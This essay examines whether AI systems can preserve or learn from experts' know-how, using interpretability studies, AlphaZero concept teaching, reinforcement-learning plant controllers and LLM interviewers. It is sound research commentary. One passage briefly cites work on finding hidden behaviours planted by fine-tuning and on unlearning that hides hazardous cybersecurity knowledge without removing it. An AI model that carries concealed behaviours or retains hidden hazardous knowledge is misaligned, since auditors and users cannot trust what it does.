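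In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata argued that this detour is mostly unnecessary. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90 per cent of those in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how broadly one defines a single job. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that researchers need about as few neurons as features to account for a model's behaviour.

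Researchers can also use descriptions of neurons to make testable predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave a second model a short description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The second model was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison was with random text, a fairly easy test.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study carried out in Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output. For example, one neuron adds the name John both in text about a password cracker called John the Ripper and in text about who wrote one of the Gospels. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact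 wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

These results concern parts of general language models, and none of them amounts to recovering a practitioner's skill. An engineer who knew that one neuron responds to falling pressure would still not know how thousands of neurons together set a valve's position. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In each of four model families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

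Researchers also risk finding patterns that mean nothing. In 2009 neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and found "responses" in its brain because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probing, sparse autoencoders and even tests that change activations can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An engineer who thinks a probe has found an operator's rule should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

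Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the field's premise that trained networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. If they are right, researchers may eventually be able to piece together an account of a skill. An organisation that has fine-tuned a model on its own records may already be able to narrow the search by checking what the training changed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the training had put there. Nobody can make a comparable check of a trainee's brain, so weights are easier to inspect, even though people can't yet read a whole skill out of them.

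### Copying

The greatest advantage of weights is that they are easy to copy. Anyone who has the file can make an exact copy within hours, and the Bridgewater team could build on Qwen3-235B because its developer had published the weights. A company with a hundred plants could install the same controller in all of them, along with any faults it had learned. A human operator's successor needs a long apprenticeship and ends up with a somewhat different skill, which may be worse or better.

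### Teaching a newcomer

Copying a model gives a plant another controller, but people have to learn from the model to get the know-how back. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can do this.

The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions were likely to involve something that the program had learned late. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the continuation it chose with those it rejected. They looked for a list of numbers, *v*, that would separate the two. If *z* is the list of activations for a position, multiplying each number in *v* by the matching activation and adding up the results gives a score,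 *v* · *z*. They required

*v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

at every step of the continuation, or the reverse if AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something. They also kept the sum of the absolute values in *v* as small as possible, so that most of its entries would be zero. Each *v* was a candidate concept.

The researchers tested whether each candidate concept was teachable by taking an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To find concepts that people might not already have, they then kept only those they could reconstruct more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

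Four grandmasters, all current or former world championship title holders, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Three of them improved from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

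In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen successfully several moves later. The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas "something new" and "not natural".

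The study is small, and Schut and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. Each grandmaster had a different set of concepts, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's play without the concepts. The players may just have learned to look for stranger moves, although the researchers think this less likely with such experienced players. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study does not show whether the players later used the ideas in their own games.

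The researchers could not say exactly what the concepts were, either. They offered rough descriptions and warned that these might miss some of the depth. They therefore conveyed the know-how through well-chosen examples, which is close to how apprentices learn. But the grandmasters had decades of experience to help them make sense of the examples, which a new operator lacks. The method also depends on a record of the continuations AlphaZero rejected, and a clone that goes straight from a temperature to a valve position doesn't produce one.

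For most trades, a willing expert is still a better teacher than a model, because a master who sees an apprentice make a mistake can respond to it straight away. A model can supply any number of examples, but the grandmasters could not try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would answer. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this in future work.

### Correcting one error

Suppose an operator has always opened a valve slowly because it sticks, and the plant replaces it. Someone can tell the operator, who will probably know to drop that habit and keep the others. A long habit can persist even after a person accepts that it is wrong, but colleagues can remind the operator if the old habit returns.

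Changing one habit in a model is more awkward. Shone and Dunlap found that a single fact usually involves many neurons, so there may be no single number to change. Engineers can train the model on corrected examples, but then have to check that the old habit is gone and nothing else has changed. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity information appeared to hide it rather than remove it. A retrained controller might likewise open the new valve normally in every test but return to the old habit in some unusual situation.

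A single error is therefore usually easier to correct in a person. But once engineers have found a correction that works in a model, they can send it to every copy, while a company with a hundred operators has to persuade each of them.

### Who is allowed to try

All these comparisons assume that somebody has access to the model. An operator whose employer rents a model may be able to give it cases and see its answers, but inspecting it requires the weights and suitable tools. A licence may also forbid copying or systematic testing, even when both are technically easy. Schut and colleagues, who worked with AlphaZero's developer, Google DeepMind, published the puzzles they had used but could not release the program's proprietary code or games. The clearest example of people recovering know-how from weights thus depended on the owner's cooperation. The neuron studies mostly avoided this problem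 by using models with published weights, but testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the same techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished designs.

In *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2025) studied how three organisations coped with models that their staff could not easily understand. A state tax office hired a vendor to predict which landowners would fall into chronic tax debt, using about 200 million records. A state health department developed a model that warned nurses in a hospital's emergency department when a waiting patient might have sepsis. An American conglomerate used a model to check the safety policies of about 80,000 new contractors a year, and a human expert could overrule the model.

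In all three, people did much of the early explaining to one another. Practitioners told data scientists which factors mattered, data scientists explained the models, and go-betweens such as a clinical director helped each side understand the other. The systems' own explanations became more important once staff were using the systems. Practitioners sometimes learned from the model as well. The hospital project showed that the existing rules for spotting sepsis were poor predictors, which led to a rethink of the criteria.

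The study is based on interviews with 11 people, and the researchers chose organisations that were making a real effort, so other workplaces may do worse. It also suggests that access to a model's know-how can be fragile. The tax office relied partly on a vendor's staff to explain its model, and a vendor can reassign those people or withdraw the model. An operator's colleagues can ask questions at shift change without depending on a vendor, but they lose that access when the operator retires.

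## What is captured when AI takes over plant control from operators?

An AI controller can replace operators without learning anything from how they worked. How much of their know-how it captures depends on whether its developers trained it on the operators' actions, the results of those actions, or a simulation of the plant.

### Why some valves stayed manual

Most controllers in the chemical industry use PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. A PID controller compares a measurement with its target and adjusts a valve by

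*K*ₚ × (error now) + *K*ᵢ × (error added up over time) + *K*d × (rate at which the error is changing),

where an engineer has to choose the three *K* values. Opening a steam valve by a point and a half for each degree of cold is PID control with only the first term. The second term corrects a small error that would otherwise persist, and the third slows the response down before it overshoots.

In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) explain that the theory behind PID control assumes a plant responds in proportion to each adjustment. This assumption is roughly true near a steady state but can be badly wrong during start-up. PID control also cannot directly enforce a limit, such as a maximum temperature. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) adds that PID control works poorly when there are several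 disturbances at once or when targets change often.

Model predictive control handles limits better. It uses equations of the plant to predict what will happen, finds the best sequence of adjustments within the limits, makes the first one, and repeats the process with new measurements. But it performs worse if the equations are wrong, and very detailed equations can take too long to solve. According to Yokogawa, model-based control also has trouble when liquids vaporise rapidly, the raw material changes a lot, or someone alters the machinery.

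Operators fill these gaps, even on automated equipment. When rain suddenly cools the plant, experienced operators may switch off the automatic control and set the valves themselves. AIChE's *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations* cites an estimate that up to 30 per cent of control loops run in manual mode, but it is a conference abstract promoting Yokogawa's AI and attributes the figure only to unnamed experts.

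### What each kind of training takes from operators

Behaviour cloning copies what the operators did, including their bad habits. Offline reinforcement learning uses the same log, but engineers also write a reward, which is a formula that scores how well the plant is running, and the program works out which recorded actions led to high scores. If operators usually opened a valve slowly and this wasted steam, the program could learn from the few times they opened it quickly that quicker was better.

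Reinforcement learning in a simulator works by having a program try valve movements on a simulated plant and keep what scores well, so it needs no record of what operators chose to do. Operators' knowledge can still enter through the design of the simulator and the reward, and through the checks people make before they let the controller operate real valves.

Plant logs may also contain less human know-how than their size suggests. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning from industry's vast records of automatic control systems. A model trained on those records would mostly learn to behave like a PID controller.

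### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. One distillation column separates the butadiene from a substance with a similar boiling point. Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the supply of waste heat varied and that rain and temperature swings also affected the column. The plant's staff had tried and failed to automate the job with conventional methods. Operators therefore adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

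In August 2020, JSR, which owned the plant at the time, began a trial with Yokogawa, partly funded by a government subsidy. Yokogawa trained a reinforcement learning algorithm on a simulator of the column. Yokogawa says it built the simulator from the plant's design information, but Control Global says the team used actual plant data. The team may have used both.

The engineers then compared the controller's choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers found a behaviour hard to explain, or could not see a clear energy saving, they went back to training the controller. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's proposed settings and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the AI moved the valves itself, within fixed limits and with the plant's existing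 alarms and automatic safety systems still active.

The AI ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. The operators were nervous at first. One member of staff recalls, in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, that several of them phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. Over the following year it kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and it used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control had. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in 2023, and by 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years.

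These figures all come from the two companies or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), the 40 per cent refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it is not a saving for the whole plant. None of the accounts gives the steam readings or the period of manual operation used as the baseline. Yokogawa also cites the same model's continued success after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown as a sign of robustness. But according to its later account, a new, more stable version took over in April 2022, after a shutdown, so it is hard to tell how well the original would have done. Four years of routine use is still good evidence that the controller works, since the company could have gone back to manual control at any time.

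The controller seems to have learned how the plant behaves, not how the operators ran it. Yokogawa says one advantage of the method is that it needs no labelled data, which here would have been examples of correct valve settings. Any plant data used to build the simulator would have included the operators' valve movements, but only as evidence of how the column responds to them. The operators' skill became unnecessary on this column, and the project did not record it anywhere.

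Some of the plant staff's knowledge did influence the result. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, says the key is to build knowledge of process control into the reward. The veterans could also object to settings during the checks. But a newcomer could not learn how a veteran ran the column in wet weather from a reward formula and a list of accepted settings.

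Operators may also have learned from the AI. One staff member says that it sometimes makes valve movements that people would never think of, and that "we humans can gain new know-how by watching this". This is plausible, since grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves. However, the same person says that a human cannot operate both valves at once, so operators might understand a movement and still be unable to reproduce it. The accounts do not report any test of what the operators learned.

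Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where, according to Yokogawa (2025), several AI controllers work in coordination. The company again trained them on a simulator first. Cook (2025) reports that the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that removes acid gases, and about 5 per cent less electricity. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* notes that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

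### HOFLON: learning from past runs

Many plants have years of logs but no good simulator. In *HOFLON*, Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) designed a form of offline reinforcement learning for these plants to use during start-ups and grade changes (switches from one version of a product to another). They write that these operations have long depended on a handful of experts, many of whom are retiring.

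HOFLON starts by learning to estimate value. The reward at each step is higher when the plant is close to its target or getting closer, and lower when the controls move abruptly. For each moment in each past run, the program adds up the rewards that followed, counting later ones for less:

*G* = *r*₀ + 0.9*r*₁ + 0.81*r*₂ + …

It then trains a model, *Q*(*s*, *a*), to predict *G* from the situation *s* and the action *a*. The prediction estimates how well the rest of the run will go after that action.

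Letting a controller pick the action with the highest estimated value is dangerous, because the model was not trained on most of the possible actions and some of its estimates for them will be far too high. A search for the highest value tends to find those overestimates.

HOFLON therefore uses a second model to measure how unfamiliar an action is. In the reactor task described below, this model compresses the 11 numbers that describe a situation and an action into four, then reconstructs the original 11 from those four. Because it was trained only on past runs, it reconstructs familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error, φ(*s*, *a*), is the penalty for leaving the range of past data.

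The controller combines the two models while the plant is running. At each step it searches for the action that gives the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − λ₁φ(*s*, *a*) − λ₂(*a* − *a*previous)².

The last term discourages sudden movements, and engineers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 12 and penalties of 4, while a more familiar one has a value of 10 and penalties of 1. HOFLON chooses the familiar action because its score after penalties is 9, compared with 8 for the other. In the reactor task, this search took about a quarter of a second on a laptop, and the controller had to act only every half hour.

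The researchers tested HOFLON on two tasks. One was to start up a polymer reactor by adjusting a chemical feed and the cooling, without letting the temperature stray. HOFLON averaged a total reward of 13,044 over 100 test runs, compared with 10,135 for the past runs and 10,583 for an established offline method that stays closer to the recorded actions. The other task was to switch a paper machine from a light grade to a much heavier one with more than twice the ash content. HOFLON controlled ash and moisture better than the past runs but was slightly worse on the paper's weight.

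Durkin and colleagues report that HOFLON's average reward was higher than the best past run's in both tasks. The size of the gain on the paper machine is unclear because their results table lists the same reward figures for past runs of the paper machine and the reactor, apparently by mistake.

All the data, including the "historical" runs, were simulated, and none came from a human operator. For each task, simple feedback controllers with randomly varied tuning ran the simulated plant 100 times to produce the past runs. In the reactor task, each controller's standard settings were multiplied by random factors between 0.3 and 1, so many of the runs were probably sluggish. HOFLON combined the good parts of mediocre runs into something better than any of them. This is a valuable result, but it is not evidence that HOFLON can beat a skilled operator, although the paper's abstract refers to going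 "beyond current expert capability". A real plant that starts up twice a year would also need 50 years to record 100 start-ups.

If HOFLON did learn from operators' logs, it would retain what scored well under the reward. An operator who starts a reactor gently to protect an ageing pump would look slow, unless the engineers knew about the pump and included its wear in the reward.

### When operators' interventions are the training data

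AI systems for waste incinerators come much closer to capturing what operators do. Household rubbish varies so much that automatic combustion control can't always keep the fire steady, so experienced operators watch the flames and step in. Several Japanese companies have built such systems from records of those interventions.

Kawasaki's *Labor-Saving Technologies for Municipal Waste Treatment Facilities and Recycling Facilities* describes a system that learns from past manual operations, sensor readings and images of the fire. When conditions resemble those in which operators intervened before, the system recommends the same intervention or makes it automatically. In a trial at a plant in Chita, the incinerator ran for two weeks without manual operation. An automatic crane also mixed the rubbish to even out its moisture, so the result was not due to the AI alone.

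JFE Engineering's *第46回優秀環境装置*, which describes its award-winning incinerator, explains that engineers analysed operating logs from several plants to find out when operators stepped in and what they did. They then turned these interventions into explicit conditions for adjusting the rubbish feed, the grate speed and two air flows. An image model trained on past pictures of the fire scores the flames roughly as an operator would.

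At the first plant, in Niigata, carbon monoxide in the chimney fell from 2.7 parts per million in July 2018 to 1.3 in July 2019, and the use of ammonia to control other pollutants fell by about 30 per cent. A comparison of two months is weak evidence because the rubbish burned may have differed. JFE Engineering puts labour costs at 60 per cent of those of a conventional incinerator. By 2021 six plants were using the system, according to Kojima (2021), *Automatic plant operation utilizing AI and big data analysis in waste-to-energy plants*.

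JFE Engineering attributes the steadier fire to consistency, since its operators had used different criteria and sometimes reacted late. Some of that variation was surely error, but some may have been a response to things the sensors missed.

The most detailed account is a 2025 guideline from NILIM, a Japanese government research institute. It describes an AI system for sewage treatment, meant to pass on veteran operators' know-how after years of falling staff numbers. An image model checks for scum and floating particles, as a veteran would. Another model determines whether to change a setting, a third suggests the new value, and a fourth forecasts the water quality.

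The system matched skilled staff on 97 per cent of 3,156 decisions in Hiroshima and on an average of 95 per cent in Funabashi. In Hiroshima, though, a decision counted as a match if staff adopted the AI's advice, and people may accept advice they would not have thought of themselves. High agreement is also easier to achieve when the right decision is usually to change nothing, and NILIM says many well-run plants seldom need to change settings such as air flow. NILIM also records that the two cities ran the trial with the companies Meidensha and NJS, so it was not an independent test.

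The system does more than most to keep its know-how visible. A diagram links the measurements to possible reasons for acting and then to a decision. It also shows how often operators changed the setting in similar past conditions. If they did so about 70 per cent of the time, staff should read this as advice to change it. A junior engineer can therefore see that the concern is, say, rising phosphorus, and can question it. Interviews with the operators also helped determine which measurements to use, because operators could mention things a statistical search might miss.

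NILIM acknowledges that the system can't reliably extrapolate to water colder than any in its records. It also can't be relied on to produce cleaner water than the plant has achieved before until operators have run the plant that way and the AI has learned from the results. Once the AI is making the decisions, the plant no longer gets new operator decisions to use as correct answers, so staff have to judge from the water quality whether the model still suits the plant.

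### Keeping a recipe that people can read

Many batch plants run on an operating recipe, a sequence of instructions like "raise the feed at this rate until the tank holds this much, then hold the temperature here". Experts usually write the recipe and tune its numbers by trial and error. Brandner and Lucia kept the sequence and used reinforcement learning to choose the numbers. Their recipe for a polymer reactor had three phases and 14 adjustable numbers, including the settings of the PID controllers that carried it out.

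In simulation, the tuned recipes finished a batch more than an hour faster on average than a recipe with fixed, hand-tuned numbers, and they broke no limits in 50 test batches. The researchers also trained 288 controllers that set the feed and temperatures directly, without a recipe. Only 58 completed all the batches in the time allowed. Even the best was slower than the hand-tuned recipe and broke limits in 1.54 per cent of recorded states. The results support building on what experts have already written down, as Kambhampati advised. However, the researchers wrote the hand-tuned recipe themselves, and a plant's veterans might have written a faster one.

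*Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) describes an earlier system that generates procedures for recovering from a malfunction. Its users first enter what they know about how the plant works. A planning program uses this to propose a sequence of steps, and reinforcement learning on a simulator finds how far to move each control. The operator then reads the procedure and an explanation of why it should work, and decides whether to use it.

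Operators can teach and correct a recipe they can read. If a new pump can't deliver the feed rate in phase two, someone can see which number is wrong and change it. It is harder to see where the numbers came from. In Brandner and Lucia's method, a neural network picks new values based on the reactor's state, so an operator can read how fast the feed will rise but not why the network chose that rate.

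## Can AI keep what retiring experts know?

Someone has to write an operating recipe while the people who understand the process are still at work. Employers often leave this too late. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* reports that Charles Poon, the carmaker's head of vehicle hardware engineering, admitted that some of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before it could use their knowledge in its automated systems. The United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons, after most of the staff who had made it were gone.

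Headcounts are a poor measure of this problem. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has put America's shortage of factory workers at 600,000. That is his own figure, and it counts unfilled jobs, not lost know-how. A plant might carry on much as before after losing 50 people whose colleagues can all do the same work, but be in serious trouble when the one person who understands its oldest boiler retires. To anticipate such losses, a manager would have to list the tasks that only one or two people can do and estimate how long a newcomer would need to learn each.

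### Aldo Cimino's rules

In the mid-1980s, Aldo Cimino, an expert on the cookers that sterilise food in cans, was about to retire from the Campbell Soup Company after 44 years. Oravec writes in *Canning Knowledge* that Campbell, instead of training apprentices, reportedly had a computer system designed to replace him. It was an expert system, a program that stores an expert's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Specialists called knowledge engineers got the rules by interviewing experts.

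Oravec describes the system's task as working out how long to cook Campbell's products. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, the text of an exhibit from the period, instead describes a program that Campbell developed with Texas Instruments to diagnose faults in the cookers. One of its rules applies when a cooling spray is at the wrong temperature. If the air signals into and out of the temperature controller are correct, but the valve that the controller operates has not opened, the diagnosis is that the valve is not working properly.

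The program worked backwards from possible conclusions. It might start with the possibility that the valve had failed, look up the conditions for that conclusion, and check them one at a time. If the valve turned out to be open, the program would drop that explanation and try another.

A newcomer could learn from such a rule to check that a part received the right command before blaming the part, but the rule doesn't state this general principle. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that systems of this kind mostly held ready-made tactics instead of first principles and often did not specify the limits of their knowledge. If Campbell had replaced an air-driven valve with an electric one, the rule's condition about air signals would no longer have made sense. An expert would probably have seen at once what to check instead, but a newcomer with only the rule would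 have had to work it out.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use. These records show that companies could build working systems, but people are more likely to publish successes than failures, and the records don't show whether a system was still running five years later. Knowledge engineers also had to revise a system's rules whenever the equipment changed, and if the expert had retired by then, they had nobody to interview.

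Getting the knowledge out of experts was the bottleneck from the start. It took many hours of an expert's time, and turning the answers into rules that fitted together took more work. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought there was a deeper difficulty. According to *Computer Chronicles Revisited 55*, which retells a 1986 American television programme, he said that people follow rules while they are learning, but with experience they recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one and do what worked then. If he was right, an expert who is asked for rules may give the ones that beginners use.

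Dreyfus estimated that expert systems could do only about 80 or 90 per cent as well as the experts, and suggested calling them "competent systems". Gary Hendrix of the software company Symantec, another guest, saw some truth in this but wanted to turn the available techniques into useful products. Their positions are compatible, because people can explain fairly well how to find a faulty valve by elimination, and a merely competent diagnosis is valuable on a night shift when no expert is there.

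### What a follow-up question brings out

Researchers responded to the bottleneck by improving the interviews. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what experts notice and decide, as well as what they do. The interviewer typically starts by reading the manuals and watching the work to learn the vocabulary and list the main tasks. Several experts then separately explain what prompts each step of each task, what they do, what alternatives they consider and how they choose. The interviewer combines their answers into a single procedure, which the experts correct. Ideally, someone who has never done the job then tries to follow it, which exposes gaps that the experts fill in without noticing. Finding these gaps matters most for decisions, which the filmed surgeons left out even more often than actions.

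In the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed from studies of fire commanders, an interviewer asks an expert about one real incident instead of the job in general. The expert chooses a difficult case they handled themselves and describes it without interruption. The interviewer then draws up a timeline and marks the points where the expert could have acted differently. For each point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, heard, expected and wanted to achieve. Finally, the interviewer asks what the expert would have done if the facts had been different.

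Suppose a retiring operator describes a night when the distillation column nearly flooded. At first she says only that the pressure started to rise, so she opened the drain by hand. When the interviewer asks whether anything had seemed odd before that, she remembers that the level reading had stopped moving. On a healthy column it always wavers a little, so she had suspected that the gauge was stuck. Asked what a trainee would have done, she says a trainee would have been pleased, because the reading was exactly on target. The interviewer then asks what she would have thought if the temperature reading had frozen at the same moment, and she says she would have suspected the computer instead of the gauge.

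Her first answer would have produced a rule about rising pressure, which any manual might contain. The follow-up questions brought out an earlier warning sign, the reason it matters, the mistake a beginner would make, and a case in which the sign means something else. Bobrow and colleagues found that many expert systems lacked limits like the last one.

Her account could still be wrong. The people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments sincerely gave false reasons for their choices, and an operator who knows how the night ended may remember being more suspicious than she was. Asking what she noticed is safer than asking why she acted, and the interviewer can check the plant's log to see when the level reading went flat. A skilled interviewer needs several hours to cover one incident this way, so few organisations could do it for everyone who leaves.

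### Language models that interview employees

A language model can conduct many interviews at once, which would remove much of the cost. For *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues built an AI interviewer to document a company's data table. It began with only the table's name and column headings. After each answer from an employee, it revised its description of the table, scored the description out of 10, listed what was missing, and decided whether to ask another question or move on to someone else. It started with junior staff to avoid burdening their managers. If an employee mentioned a colleague who might know more, it interviewed that colleague next.

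The researchers tested the interviewer in simulated companies, where they scattered the facts by using a model of how infections spread. One employee started with complete knowledge and passed facts on to contacts, at a rate that declined over time:

β(*t*) = β₀ × e^(−γ*t*).

Here β₀ is the starting rate, *t* is time, and γ determines how quickly people stop sharing. If γ is 0.1 per day, for example, the rate halves about every seven days. Many employees therefore ended up knowing something about the table but not everything.

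Over 864 simulations, the interviewer learned everything about the table 94.9 per cent of the time. It could do so without reaching the one specialist who knew everything at the start. This would be useful in a real company, where a departing analyst's colleagues may together know most of what the analyst knows, though nobody has compiled it.

But the employees were language models too, and the researchers had supplied them with the facts. They could easily put what they knew into words, and they weren't busy, forgetful or reluctant to share. The 94.9 per cent therefore measures how well the interviewer finds and assembles facts that somebody can state, which is the easiest part of what Collins calls relational knowledge. It does not show whether a model would have asked the column operator about the minutes before the pressure rose. The researchers all work with Kunumi, the company that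 funded the study, so an independent trial with real employees would be especially valuable.

### Watching experts instead of asking them

Another way to use language models avoids the interview. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* describes an experiment that used real conversations in which tutors taught maths to young children. Each excerpt ended with a pupil's mistake and came with two replies, a novice tutor's and the one an expert would have given. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and summarised their thinking in a three-step guide. The new team gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to write its own guide to how the experts thought.

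The team then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths and analysed the replies of 456 of them. Each participant received one of the guides, or none, and replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful and how caring they were. Novices with no guide averaged 0.84 points below the experts. Those with the interview guide averaged 0.43 below, and those with the guide GPT-4o wrote from the conversations averaged 0.09 above. The difference between the two guides was statistically significant. Novices given a guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as those with the interview guide.

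The researchers say this confirms Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. However, their breakdown of the scores suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. The model's guide was clearly better only at making replies more caring. It had one step for acknowledging the pupil's effort and another for ending with encouragement. The interview guide also mentioned encouragement, but only as one of ten options under a broader step. So the experts had put this knowledge into words, but the guide gave it little prominence. When the researchers made GPT-4o fit its guide into three steps as well, the advantage over the interview guide disappeared, even though the model had seen the same conversations.

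The scoring is another weakness. In a companion test, GPT-4o answered the pupils itself, and its replies without a guide scored only about 0.04 points below the experts' on a scale that also counted how human the replies sounded. One of those replies simply gave the pupil the answer. If the scale barely separates expert teachers from an unguided model, novices who reach the experts' score have not necessarily learned what the experts know. The researchers did have eight experienced tutors rate a sample of 40 replies and repeated the scoring with other models, but they did not measure whether pupils learned more.

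Still, the approach avoids the problem that held up the knowledge engineers, because the experts only had to do their job. It also produced a guide that a successor can read. The conversations showed a novice and an expert responding to the same mistake, which an ordinary work log rarely does. An employer could create such a record before an expert retires by collecting cases that junior staff have handled and asking the expert how they would have handled each. Most people would find that easier than explaining their whole approach, and the cases would remain useful for training even if the model's guide were poor.

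### Something to read or only something to consult

Many organisations have years of reports, emails and notes by people who are about to leave, and can load them into an assistant that staff question in ordinary language. Such assistants usually work by retrieval. The software splits the documents into passages, finds those most relevant to the question, and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. The tutoring researchers also tried retrieval, with all 420 of their training conversations available to the model, and reached the same main findings.

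If an assistant shows the passages behind its answer, a successor can check them, read the rest of the document and notice that it is ten years old. Without them, the successor has to trust the answer. Either way, the assistant depends on what the expert wrote, and an expert who thinks it obvious that a healthy gauge wavers is unlikely to have written that down. Vendors can easily report how many questions an assistant answers, but that number doesn't measure how much of the expert's ability has survived. A more convincing trial would give some successors the assistant and others just the documents, then compare how well they handle new cases, first with that help and later without it.

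Video and sensors can record manual work that documents leave out. A successor can watch a difficult repair as often as necessary, which helps most if the expert has explained what to look for in the recording. If the employer uses the recordings to train a robot and then deletes them, the successor cannot learn from them.

The same choice arises when a company fine-tunes a model on expert judgements. At Bridgewater, the investors' written instructions brought most of the gain, although The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) states that writing better prompts did not work. A newcomer could study those instructions but can only consult the fine-tuned model. But the labelled documents still exist, and Bridgewater could use them as practice material, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's puzzles. Whether a programme leaves a successor anything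 to learn from therefore depends partly on whether the employer keeps the training records and lets people use them.

### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford brought back people as well as improving its software. In June 2026, its executives told reporters that the company had taken on about 350 veteran engineers over three years. Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* traces the remarks to a press call that Bloomberg reported. Rogelberg says the engineers included people from Ford's suppliers, and GoAuto says Ford promoted some of them from within, though headlines described them as rehired. Poon said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and adjusting its design requirements would be enough to produce high-quality vehicles.

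The veterans reprogrammed AI tools that had performed badly, but Ford also gave them work that did not depend on AI. They train junior engineers and run compulsory weekly reviews to look for likely failures in a design before it reaches the factory. The Straits Times column argues that the veterans were there to train the machines, which covers only part of this work.

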